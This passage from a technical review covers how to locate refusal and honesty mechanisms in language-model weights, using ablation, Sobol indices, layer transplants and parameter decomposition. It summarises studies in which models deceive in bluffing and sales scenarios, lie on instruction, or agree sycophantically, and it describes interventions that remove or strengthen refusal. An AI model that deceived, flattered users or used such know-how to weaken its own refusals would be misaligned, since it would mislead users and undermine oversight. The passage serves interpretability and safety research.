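Li, Cao and colleagues interpret the losses on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) as a sign that the neurons encode truthfulness in general. General damage to the model would produce the same losses, and neither benchmark had a random control. OLMo-2-7B lost only 1.4 points on TruthfulQA but fell on MMLU almost to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Qwen2.5-3B gives the best evidence for a specific effect, because it lost seven points on TruthfulQA and almost nothing elsewhere.

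On TruthfulQA, four of the six models dropped to within one percentage point of 50%, the score expected from guessing between two answers. They had stopped distinguishing true answers from false ones, rather than starting to prefer the false ones. Only Llama-3.1-8B fell clearly below 50%, and some of its replies may not have been valid answer letters.

All three tests also require the model to answer with a letter. A neuron that helps the model turn its chosen answer into "A" or "B" would pass every step of the selection, and removing it would lower all three scores. Lettered questions that don't depend on factual knowledge, such as which of two words is longer, would test for this.

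The effect sizes also warrant some caution, because the team tuned the selection threshold by hand for each model, between 1% and 25%, until suppression made a noticeable difference without ruining the model's ability to follow instructions. This tuning weakens the protection that splitting the data was meant to give.

### Locating deliberate falsehoods

Merrill and Srivastava (2026) provide the strongest evidence on deception in *The Point of No Return*, because they did not tell their models to lie. They placed four reasoning models in five situations that reward deception: playing a bluffing card game, guiding someone through a maze, giving investment advice, selling a used car and negotiating a job offer. The true state of each situation determined whether an answer was deceptive, so labelling needed no human judgement.

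Researchers sampled 50 continuations from each of many points in a model's written reasoning and counted how many ended in deception. Sometimes a single sentence raised this rate by more than 30 percentage points. At such sentences, they replaced the activations of some attention heads with those from an honest continuation of the same reasoning, and measured how much less likely the deceptive sentence became. They ranked heads with a gradient-based estimate and kept the smallest set whose replacement at least halved that sentence's probability on validation examples from the card game.

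These sets contained 8 to 128 heads, or 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's total. In the four other situations, replacing the activations of the same heads lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence by 31% to 77%. Doing this with random heads usually lowered it by less than 15%, though by about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B. Activations from unrelated deceptive sentences also had less effect than honest ones, so disruption alone doesn't explain the result.

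The main measure concerns one sentence, and a model could still deceive with another. Merrill and Srivastava tested this in one model by steering the selected heads towards honesty for the first 50 tokens, and deception fell from 63% to 52% of continuations. Another limitation is that any move off the shortest route through the maze counts as deceptive, even an honest mistake.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, tested more directly whether a model keeps its factual knowledge when heads are silenced. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 15 heads that responded most strongly to a user's false belief were also among the top 15 for false statements in general. Silencing the shared heads raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts went from 69% to 70%. The same test in Qwen3-8B is uninformative because accuracy was 50% both before and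 after, which is no better than guessing if half the statements were true.

Pandey argues that these heads carry a signal that a statement is wrong. If so, other components must be able to do the same job, because the model judges facts equally well without these heads. The redundancy was clearer in 70-billion-parameter models, where ablation no longer showed that the shared heads were necessary. Ahmad and colleagues saw a related effect with single neurons. After they ablated the main truth detector, some others that had been inactive began to support the model's verdict.

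A third study offers a simple way to rule out general damage. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about facts that it almost always got right when asked normally. After they zeroed 12 of its 1,024 heads, it gave false answers about as often as it did without the instruction. A damaged model would rarely give correct answers by accident, so a perturbation that turns lies into true answers is good evidence that the knowledge survived. The tests of truth neurons need a separate check for damage because their perturbations turn true answers into false ones. However, the 12 heads may carry out the instruction to lie and have little to do with lies that a model tells unprompted.

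Huan and colleagues chose the heads greedily. At each step, they added the head whose removal most reduced lying, with the previously chosen heads already removed. This takes about 12,200 tests for 12 heads, compared with 1,026,000 runs for the pick-freeze design described earlier. Searching again after each removal can reveal backup heads, but the method can still miss an OR pair.

A set of neurons that affects honesty may not be the only one that does. *H-Neurons* (2025) linked a very small number of neurons to invented answers and reported that amplifying them made models more sycophantic and more willing to follow harmful instructions. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B. Silencing nine such neurons lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered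 it to 48.2%. Of 22 neurons selected on three datasets, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons outside the selection, and none was selected on all three. The selection method tends to pick one neuron from a correlated group more or less arbitrarily. Perturbing the weights independently would avoid that problem, although neurons that have the same function would still show up as interactions.

### What a Sobol analysis of honesty would need

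A variance-based analysis would have to ask every perturbed network the same question neutrally and under pressure. Suppose that the intact model's log-odds of giving the true answer are 6 when asked neutrally and −2 under pressure. The gap of 8 seems a natural score for dishonesty, but two very different perturbations can close it:

| Network | Neutral question | Under pressure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
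| Intact | 6 | −2 | 8 |
| No longer lies | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| No longer knows the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As with harmful and benign prompts, the analyst therefore needs separate indices for the gap and for the neutral log-odds. The best candidates for weights linked to honesty would have a high total index for the gap and a low one for the neutral log-odds. A simple count of lies would be misleading, because under the rules of Ren and colleagues a network that produced only gibberish would be counted as having no beliefs and so as never lying.

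To study admissions of ignorance, an analyst could use the refusal gap as the behaviour score and a probe like the one Shi and colleagues used to check whether the network still separates answerable from unanswerable questions. A fixed probe might fail because a perturbation moved this information rather than removing it, so the analyst would have to retrain the probe on a sample of the perturbed networks.

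The perturbation should also remove as few other functions as possible. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) points out that zeroing a head removes all its functions, while replacing its activations with those from a matched prompt changes only the part that depends on the user's opinion. For weights, the closest equivalent is to switch groups at random between their values before and after fine-tuning, as Shi and colleagues did for one chosen set. Asking every question in both forms would double the 6.6 million passes estimated earlier for 64 layer groups and 100 prompts.

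## Why a single weight is often the wrong unit

Even exact Sobol indices for every weight may not show where a model's refusals or honest answers come from. Thousands of weights may each contribute a tiny share of the effect, and the size of each share can depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Weights can also replace one another or contribute to several behaviours at once. The worked examples below are original calculations, not published results.

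### One direction, 4,096 small indices

Suppose a behaviour score depends only on the sum of 4,096 weights, and an analyst adds independent Gaussian noise of the same size to each. Every weight contributes the same variance, so each has an index of 1/4,096, or about 0.00024. The analyst then rotates the coordinates so that the first axis points in the direction that increases every weight equally, and the other 4,095 are perpendicular to it. This noise has the same distribution after any rotation, so the standard method still applies. The first coordinate now has an index of 1 and the others have an index of 0. Both analyses correctly describe the same function and noise.

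A single weight may well be the wrong unit for refusal. A direction in activation space is a fixed pattern across the coordinates of the residual stream. According to Zong and colleagues, one team found that a single direction strongly mediates refusal in each chat model it studied, while another argues that refusal involves multi-dimensional cones containing many such directions. Either way, the pattern can involve thousands of coordinates.

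Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, used this idea to strengthen refusals. They made a small change to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, to move the model's activations slightly towards refusal. In Yi-6B-Chat, the share of harmful requests refused rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, while compliance with harmless requests fell from 99.6% to 97.7%. The change to each matrix was the product of two vectors, so it generally altered every entry a little. Small changes spread across many weights can therefore strengthen refusal, though the refusals the model learned in training may not be spread as widely.

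By the weight counts given earlier, the matrices that write to the stream have about 84 million weights per layer at a width of 4,096, or 2.7 billion in a model with 32 layers. If these weights shared the variance equally, each would have an index of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. But their average index depends on the coordinates chosen for the stream. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, shows that a transformer computes the same function if one rotates the stream and adjusts every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. A suitable rotation turns a single refusal direction into a single coordinate. Only one row of each writing matrix then affects that coordinate, so the variance is shared among 655,360 weights, and their average index is 4,096 times as large.

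Some coordinates are not arbitrary. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the network computes. An index for a neuron is therefore less arbitrary than an index for one coordinate of the residual stream. Training can also give some stored coordinates an unusual role, as the few critical weights in models such as OLMo show.

An effect spread thinly over many weights is a problem for every score that rates weights one at a time, including gradients and magnitude, because each weight contributes little. The indices are correct but too small to detect. An analyst could check for thin spread by perturbing random groups of weights together. If the effect is additive and evenly spread, each random tenth of the weights has a first-order index of about 0.1. If a few weights dominate, most of these groups have an index near zero and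 a few have a large one.

### Rescaling a neuron

A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. With one incoming weight $u$ and one outgoing weight $v$, its contribution for an input $x$ is $v\max(0, ux)$. Multiplying $u$ by any positive number and dividing $v$ by the same number leaves the function unchanged, as Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*.

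The indices do change, however, if the analyst adds noise of equal size to both weights. Let $u$, $v$ and $x$ all be 1, and let the noise be weak. Both weights have a slope of 1, so each explains half the variance. Multiplying $u$ by 10 and dividing $v$ by 10 changes the slopes to 0.1 for $u$ and 10 for $v$. The squared slopes are 0.01 and 100, so the incoming weight now explains about 0.01% of the variance and the outgoing weight about 99.99%.

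The rescaling also affects the indices of weights outside that neuron. If a third weight elsewhere in the network has a slope of 1, its index falls from 1/3 to about 0.01 after the rescaling, because the total variance has grown. One neuron with unbalanced weights can therefore lower the index of every other weight towards the detection threshold.

The weights in an attention head can also be rescaled without changing its output. The head multiplies queries by keys, so doubling the query weights and halving the key weights has no net effect. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rescaled trained models in this way, checked that their predictions had not changed, and then ranked the heads again by the size of their gradients. In 66 tests on text classifiers, the median overlap between the old and new top three was one head. Kim also proves that rescaling can put the heads in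 any order, as long as none of the gradients involved is zero.

Such differences can matter a great deal when someone acts on the ranking. Rescaling one film-review sentiment classifier left its predictions unchanged but changed 4 of the 22 heads selected for pruning. After pruning, one version was 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%.

The eight public models Kim examined were only mildly unbalanced. Balancing their paired matrices required scaling factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Under weak equal noise, a scaling factor of 0.837 changes the ratio of query variance to key variance by a factor of about two, far less than in the tenfold example. But Kim notes that common compression steps deliberately rescale weights, so a compressed copy of a model could give quite different indices from the original.

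Noise proportional to each weight's size solves this problem, because a 1% change to $u$ has the same effect in both versions. Setting a weight to zero also solves it, because zero stays zero when rescaled. Products of weight and gradient, such as SNIP, are the same in both versions too, because the two scaling factors cancel.

### Rotating the inside of an attention head

These remedies fail for another change of coordinates. Inside a head, the value matrix produces a short list of numbers and the output matrix converts it into an addition to the stream. No nonlinear function acts on the individual numbers in between. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) shows that one can therefore rotate the list after the value matrix and undo the rotation in the output matrix:

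$$(X W_V^\top)\,W_O^\top = (X W_V^\top R)(R^\top W_O^\top),$$

where $X$ is the head's input and $R$ is any rotation. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) extends this from rotations to every invertible change of basis. Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) finds that the same freedom remains there, with one change of basis for each group. In a head with 128 internal numbers, a rotation alone has 8,128 angles that the analyst could choose freely.

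A head with two internal numbers shows how rotation affects the indices. Its value weights are 1 and 0, and so are its output weights. For an input of 1, it contributes $1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1$. Rotating by 45 degrees turns each pair into about 0.71 and 0.71, and the contribution is still $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. If each weight is switched off half the time, the original head contributes only when both weights of 1 are on. Each of those weights therefore has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3, while the weights of 0 have no effect. In the rotated version, all four weights have a first-order index of 1/6 and a total index of 1/3.

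| Way of scoring a weight | After rescaling a ReLU neuron | After rotating a head's value and output matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | changes | changes |
| Gradient, or Fisher information alone | changes | changes |
| SNIP | stays the same | changes |
| Optimal Brain Damage | stays the same | changes |
| Sobol index, equal noise | changes | changes |
| Sobol index, proportional noise | stays the same | changes |
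| Sobol index, switching off | stays the same | changes |

A change of basis that is not a rotation can have even larger effects. A LoRA adapter is also a product of two matrices, and changing its internal basis leaves that product unchanged. But Kim proves that deleting one internal coordinate can then change the product by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on the basis.

Kim's check would work for Sobol indices too. The analyst rewrites the model with a random rotation in every head, confirms that the outputs match, and repeats the analysis. Sampling error will change the ranking a little, so the analyst also repeats the analysis in the original coordinates. If the ranking changes much more under rotation than between the two original runs, it depends on the coordinates and doesn't describe the function the model computes.

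### Many interchangeable weights

The earlier examples with two and ten redundant weights are cases of a general formula. Suppose that any one of $k$ weights is enough for a refusal and that each stays on with probability 1/2. The model fails to refuse only if all $k$ are off, which has a probability of $2^{-k}$. The variance of the score is therefore $2^{-k}(1 - 2^{-k})$. With one particular weight on, the model always refuses, and with it off, the model fails with probability $2^{-(k-1)}$. The variance of these two means is $2^{-2k}$, and dividing by the total variance gives the first-order index:

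$$S_i = \frac{1}{2^k - 1}, \qquad T_i = \frac{2^{k-1}}{2^k - 1}.$$

The total index comes from the runs in which the other $k-1$ weights are all off, because weight $i$ affects the output only in those runs.

| Interchangeable weights | Runs without a refusal | $S$ of each weight | Sum of all $S$ | $T$ of each weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 0.032 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
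| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.00098 | 0.0098 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.00000095 | 0.000019 | 0.50 |

The total index stays near 1/2 as $k$ grows, but fewer and fewer runs contribute to its estimate. With ten weights and a pick-freeze design of 1,000 rows, exchanging one weight changes the outcome in about one row on average. Estimating the frequency of such changes to within about 10% takes roughly 100 cases, which requires about 100,000 rows. With 20 weights, the same precision requires over 100 million rows.

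Engineers who study rare failures of structures and machines have the same difficulty. In an example from *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012), the system fails in about 1.4% of runs. With 600,000 runs, the estimates of the total indices were stable, but some small first-order indices still had large relative errors.

Making an outcome rarer also increases interaction by itself. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) analyses a system that fails when the sum of three independent inputs passes a threshold. The interaction among all three takes a growing share of the variance as failure becomes either very rare or nearly certain, even though the inputs are only added together. So, as with the saturated scores discussed earlier, a large gap between first-order and total indices doesn't prove redundancy.

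Failures become more common when the analyst switches the candidate weights off more often. If $p$ is the probability that a weight stays on, the total index is $p/(1-(1-p)^k)$. For $k = 10$ weights and $p = 0.067$, the model fails to refuse in half of the runs, and each weight has a first-order index of 0.07 and a total index of 0.13. These indices are much easier to estimate. But the analyst can do this only with a short list of candidates, because a network with 93% of all its weights off would not work.

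### Measured self-repair

Researchers have mostly measured how language models compensate for damage to layers and attention heads, so it is uncertain how much they compensate for damage to single weights. In the experiment described earlier, McGrath and colleagues found that after damage to a middle layer, later layers made up for about 70% of the fall in the preferred token's logit. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the effect.

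*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found that compensation for removing a single head varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Part of this compensation comes from normalization. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the remaining contributions are larger after the division. This made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, although the paper treats the figure as a rough guide. The effect would appear as interaction in a Sobol analysis, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

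Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, looked for backups directly in a well-studied task where GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the copying of the name, and eight others are known backups. Removing the three main heads lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28 logits, from a starting value of 2.57. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

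Gong and colleagues also prove that scores from the intact model can be useless for finding backups. They construct a case in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, the same derivative and the same effect when removed alone. No score based on these three quantities can distinguish them, including the usual gradient scores and single ablations. The proof does not apply to the total index, because that index includes runs with the main component off.

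Their own method removes each candidate once with the main heads present and once without them, then ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. The change in a candidate's effect on the logits is exactly the sum of its interactions with the main heads, including those among three or more heads. The method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. It takes only two runs per candidate, but the analyst has to know the main components first. When the team started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking was worse than chance.

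Compensation may be weaker in large models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied the same type of task in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. When they removed heads that together directly contributed 0.5 logits, the smallest model compensated for the entire loss, while the largest still lost about 0.38 logits.

The team also perturbed the weights of selected heads by storing them in 4 bits. When they deliberately used crude rounding on ten heads in the smallest model, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. With better rounding, 55% of the damage reached the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest.

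The large models still have backups. In the 12-billion-parameter model, preventing selected heads from responding increased the loss from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. However, most of the positive response there came from 34 heads, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model. A Sobol analysis of a small model could therefore be misleading about redundancy in a large one. All these results come from one narrow task, and nobody has shown that refusal follows the same trend.

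Some compensation comes from components that oppose the main one rather than replace it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the GPT-2 task to two heads that normally reduce the logit of the predicted name. They reduce it less when the main heads are removed. These heads resemble the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found.

Counterweights and backups affect a component's indices differently. Suppose a main component adds 1 to the score and a counterweight cancels 70% of that. Removing the main component lowers the score by only 0.3, so ablation makes it look weak. But if each is on half the time, the main component has a first-order index of 0.63 and a total index of 0.82. A component with an equally good backup has indices of 0.33 and 0.67, respectively. First-order indices are therefore much less likely to miss a component with a counterweight than one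 with many backups.

### Weights that serve several features

A weight can have a high index for refusal without being specific to refusal. Networks appear to represent more features (such as "this text is French" or "this request is harmful") than they have dimensions. They can do so by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition.

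Suppose a network represents three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart and the first along the horizontal axis. If the network reads each feature along its own direction, it recovers a strength of 1 for the feature that is present and −0.5 for each of the two that are absent, an unwanted signal called interference. Setting a weight that scales the horizontal coordinate to zero removes the first feature and reduces the strength of each of the others, when present, from 1 to 0.75. If the first feature stood for harmful requests, the weight would have a high index for refusal, but removing it would also damage two unrelated features.

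Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured such interference in a one-layer transformer they trained with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote its MLP in terms of 4,096 features that are easier to interpret than neurons, then multiplied the matrices together to get the direct connection between every pair of tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million "virtual weights" in all.

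They scored each virtual weight by its effectiveness, an estimate of how much removing it would change the output probabilities, averaged over about 537 million tokens. For a sample of weights they also measured helpfulness, the change in the model's loss when they removed the weight. This took a billion tokens, because a typical weight lowers the loss on some tokens and raises it on others.

Large virtual weights were often unimportant. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever this connection has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness was about a thousandth that of the most effective connections from the same token. Magnitude is therefore an unreliable guide to importance, even when the units on both ends are easy to interpret.

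Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 (the trained model's loss was 3.38), and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, with the best at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so effectiveness alone could not separate them.

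A very large number of connections were still useful. Almost half of the 7,765 sampled weights had a positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the virtual weights would account for 90% of the total, but that is about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as the model's actual parameters. They suspect that the choice of tokens and features as units is the cause, and that other units might give a much sparser description.

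A virtual weight is a sum of products of actual weights, so editing a single parameter cannot delete it in isolation. For example, the network represents "IN" with 256 numbers, and changing any one of them alters the direct connections from "IN" to all 4,096 possible next tokens, including the useful ones and the one to "utions". The experiment used a tiny model and general prediction loss, so it shows that harmful interference exists in a trained transformer, but not how much of it affects refusal or honesty in a chat model.

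Shared use limits every weight-level score, because the problem lies in the weight's function and not in how the analyst measures it.

To detect weights that affect more than one behaviour, an analyst can score the same perturbed networks on several behaviours, including ones close to refusal. This requires extra prompts but no new perturbations.

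## Measuring groups of weights and learned components instead

An analyst can avoid some of these problems by perturbing a whole matrix, attention head or layer as one unit and computing a grouped index for it. This makes a thinly spread effect easy to detect. If the behaviour score depends on the sum of 4,096 weights, each weight has an index of 1/4,096, but a group containing all of them has an index of 1. Backups are also easier to find, provided they are in the same group. If ten interchangeable weights are switched off independently, each half the time, all ten are off in only 1 run in 1,024. Switching them off together half the time removes the refusal in half the runs. Grouping also reduces the computation, because the number of pick-freeze runs depends on the number of groups.

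### Groups and changes of coordinates

Grouping also removes the dependence on rotation inside an attention head. Suppose that someone rotates the value matrix $W_V$ to $R^\top W_V$ and undoes the rotation in the output matrix. The analyst then adds a matrix $E$ of independent Gaussian noise, with the same variance for every entry:

$$R^\top W_V + E = R^\top (W_V + RE).$$

Adding $E$ to the rotated matrix therefore has the same effect on the head's output as adding $RE$ to the original. Rotating this kind of noise does not change its distribution, so the index of the whole matrix stays the same. The same argument applies to the output matrix.

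In the earlier head with two internal numbers, the value weights are 1 and 0, and so are the output weights. Under weak noise, each weight of 1 explains half the variance. After a 45-degree rotation, each of the four weights explains a quarter. The value matrix as a whole explains half both before and after the rotation.

Rescaling one matrix against the other is still a problem, as it was for single weights. Making the noise proportional to each matrix's overall size solves this, and rotation leaves that size unchanged. Other changes of basis can still alter the indices of the separate matrices. They don't affect the result of switching off the whole head, because the head then adds nothing to the residual stream in any basis.

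Measuring groups gives less detail than measuring single weights. An index of 0.3 for a layer with 200 million weights does not show which of them matter. Effects can also cancel within a group. If some weights in a head raise the refusal log-odds by 2 and others lower them by 2, switching off the head changes nothing and its index is zero. The usual groups also follow the architecture, but a mechanism may not. A mechanism that spans three heads would appear as three interacting groups.

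### Transplanting groups of weights

Zong and colleagues directly tested groups of weights for refusal by transplanting them between models. In the first pair, the safety-trained donor was RealSafe-R1-7B and the recipient was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, both with 28 layers. In the second, the donor was saferlhf_ultra_sft and the recipient was Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers. The second donor started from the instruct version of Llama, so if the recipient was the plain pretrained version, the transplants also carried over general chat training.

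For each of three benchmarks, the team kept 30 harmful prompts that only the donor refused, so the recipient scores 0 and the donor 30. The table shows how many of the 30 each hybrid refused.

| Weights copied | Qwen pair: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench | Llama pair: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
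| First half of the layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In all six comparisons, MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights. But going by the models' published dimensions, the MLPs also have about seven times as many weights as attention in the Qwen pair and about four times as many in the Llama pair. In two of the three tests on the Qwen pair, attention restored more refusals per weight.

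The team then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers. They searched greedily, starting with the block that restored the most refusals and adding the best remaining block at each step. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, one for each pair and benchmark, but on some benchmarks the margin was tiny or absent. On SGXSTest, five of the seven blocks restored three refusals each for the Qwen pair, and no block restored any for the Llama pair. The team broke such ties by counting other safe answers. In a later test of the Qwen pair with 100 harmful prompts, layers 8 to 11 restored 13 refusals, and the next best block, layers 20 to 23, restored 11.

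In five of the six searches, adding a block sometimes reduced the number of refusals. The Qwen hybrid refused 24 TwinPrompt prompts with six blocks and 19 with all seven. Adding a seventh block to the Llama hybrid reduced its refusals on SGXSTest from 8 to 4. Zong and colleagues conclude that the blocks' effects don't add up independently.

Chance may explain many of these declines. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6, so the same hybrid can answer a prompt differently on another run. The hybrid with all seven blocks is the same whatever order the search added them in, but in a separate test of 30 harmless prompts, the published counts of prompts it wrongly refused are 3, 3 and 6. The greedy search also makes a late decline more likely, because each early step picks the highest of several noisy counts, while the last step has only one block left to try. In the 100-prompt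 test, the final decline was from 64 to 61.

The results on over-refusal are mixed. The benign prompts were filtered in an analogous way, so they are probably prompts that the donor wrongly refused, and the counts show how many of those mistakes the hybrid repeated. The Qwen hybrid with all the MLP weights wrongly refused 33 of 100 such prompts and correctly refused 61 prompts in the harmful set. The hybrid with the attention weights wrongly refused 2 and correctly refused 8. The Llama hybrid with all the MLP weights wrongly refused 3 of 18 benign prompts on SGXSTest. The models in both pairs have between 7 and 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the same layers would matter in larger models.

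### Interactions between transplanted layers

The published counts are enough to work out some interactions. For the Llama pair on TwinPrompt, the eight blocks restored 3 refusals in total when transplanted one at a time, but 21 when transplanted together. The difference is far too large to be chance, but it may come partly from measuring the effect by counting refusals, because effects that are purely additive in log-odds can look like an interaction in the counts.

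The Qwen pair has an interaction in the opposite direction within layers 8 to 11. On AdvBench, layer 8 alone restored 6 refusals and layer 9 alone restored 5, but the two together restored only 2. The interaction is $2 - 6 - 5 + 0 = -9$. If each layer is transplanted half the time, the first-order index is 0.10 for layer 8 and 0.01 for layer 9. The remaining 0.89 of the variance comes from their interaction.

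Zong and colleagues tested every combination of these four layers, which allows a complete grouped Sobol analysis. The following indices were calculated for this report from their AdvBench counts, with each layer transplanted half the time.

| Layer | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

Random variation in the answers could produce all of the 43% of the variance attributed to interactions. If every answer were an independent draw at the hybrid's average refusal rate, each count would have a variance of about 4 between repeated runs. Over the 11 interaction terms, this would add about 2.8 to the variance, the same amount as the interactions in the table. The same calculation gives a similar result for the other two benchmarks. The true noise is probably smaller, since some prompts get the same answer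 every time. The count of zero for the unmodified recipient may also be too low, because the team chose prompts that it had answered, and it might refuse a few of them on another run.

A better experiment would test all 128 combinations of the seven blocks, which is not much larger than a greedy search that already tests 28 of them. Scoring each combination by refusal log-odds on a few hundred prompts would give every sensitivity index and interaction for the blocks, without sampling answers.

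### Finding interactions among attention heads

Testing every combination of 96 attention heads is impossible, since there are 4,560 pairs and 142,880 triples alone. *ProxySPEX* avoids this by assuming that only a few Walsh coefficients are large, and that a large coefficient for a set of heads usually comes with large ones for its subsets. It first switches heads on and off at random and records the score for each mask. It then fits gradient-boosted trees to these results. This model sums many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

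A decision tree represents an interaction by splitting on one head and then, depending on the result, on another. For the AND rule, the tree first splits on $w_1$. If $w_1$ is off, the score is 0. If it is on, the tree splits on $w_2$ and returns 0 if $w_2$ is off and 1 if it is on. The method converts each split into coefficients by taking half the sum and half the difference of its two branches. The split on $w_2$ has an average of 1/2 and a coefficient of −1/2 for $w_2$. Combining this with the branch where $w_1$ is off, which is always 0, gives the expansion of AND shown earlier.

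After adding up the trees, the method keeps only the largest coefficients. Because the masks switch each head off half the time, the squared coefficients give first-order and total indices directly. The method also preserves the coefficients' signs, so it can distinguish AND from OR.

In the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the team studied three sets of 96 heads, taken from the first three layers, three in the middle and the last three. For each set, they tried 5,000 random masks and scored each mask by the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. This took about two and a half hours on a single graphics processor. A pick-freeze design with $N = 1{,}000$ would need 98,000 runs. The team then used the fitted coefficients to choose which heads to remove and tested the pruned models on the remaining 111 questions. These models were more accurate than those pruned with an additive fit to the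 same data, or with the best of 5,000 random choices. This is good evidence that the interactions were real, because an additive fit can't use them.

Refusal could violate both assumptions. If any one of ten heads is enough for a refusal, the variance is spread equally over 1,023 terms, so no small set of coefficients describes it. An XOR of two heads has a pair term but no single-head terms, and in the paper's simulations the trees do poorly on sparse functions of that kind. The evidence that interactions are usually nested comes from masking words and parts of images, not heads. Studying three layers at a time also leaves out any backup in a distant layer. Extending the masks to all 1,024 heads would include those backups, but a model with half its heads off would probably not work.

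### Learning the groups from the network

Heads and layers are convenient groups, but nothing guarantees that a network's mechanisms follow their boundaries. Parameter decomposition tries to learn better ones. It writes the network's weights as a sum of parameter components, chosen so that only a few of them matter for any particular input. In recent versions, each weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces:

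$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Each piece responds to activations along one direction, $v_c$, and writes its output along another, $u_c$. A piece usually contributes a little to every entry of the matrix, so it can represent a mechanism spread thinly across many weights as one unit. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact.

The first version was attribution-based parameter decomposition, published in early 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three main weaknesses of this method. Each component took as much memory as the whole network. The user had to guess in advance how many components an input would need. The method also chose the active components using gradients, which are often a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed.

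The stochastic version replaces the gradients with random ablation. A small auxiliary network predicts an importance between 0 and 1 for each component on each input, and the method multiplies the component by a random number between that importance and 1. Training keeps the output close to the original while pushing the importances towards zero. A component can get a low importance only if the network still works when that component and others are partly or wholly removed at random.

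Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One packed five features into two dimensions, and the method recovered all five directions almost exactly. Another used 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions. In the matrix that feeds those neurons, the method found one component for each function, spread over many neurons. An index for a single neuron would have mixed several functions.

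Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied the method to GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant and one about the golfer Tiger Woods. They found 96 active components. Suppressing the directions specific to one athlete made the model much less likely to name that athlete's sport and had little effect on its prediction for the other athlete.

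The adversarial version, from the interpretability company Goodfire, was the first to cover a full language model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (May 2026), Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, excluding its embedding matrices. Their method adds a search for the combination of supposedly unimportant components whose removal does the most damage, and trains the decomposition to withstand that removal. Random masks can miss such combinations. For example, if two components cancel each other, removing both does no harm, but removing either one alone does.

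The decomposition has about 10,000 components in use, and an average of 205 matter at each token position. Most components in the query and key matrices have weight in every attention head of their layer. This is weak evidence that they function across several heads, as Braun and colleagues note, but it suggests that a grouped index for each head might split many mechanisms between groups.

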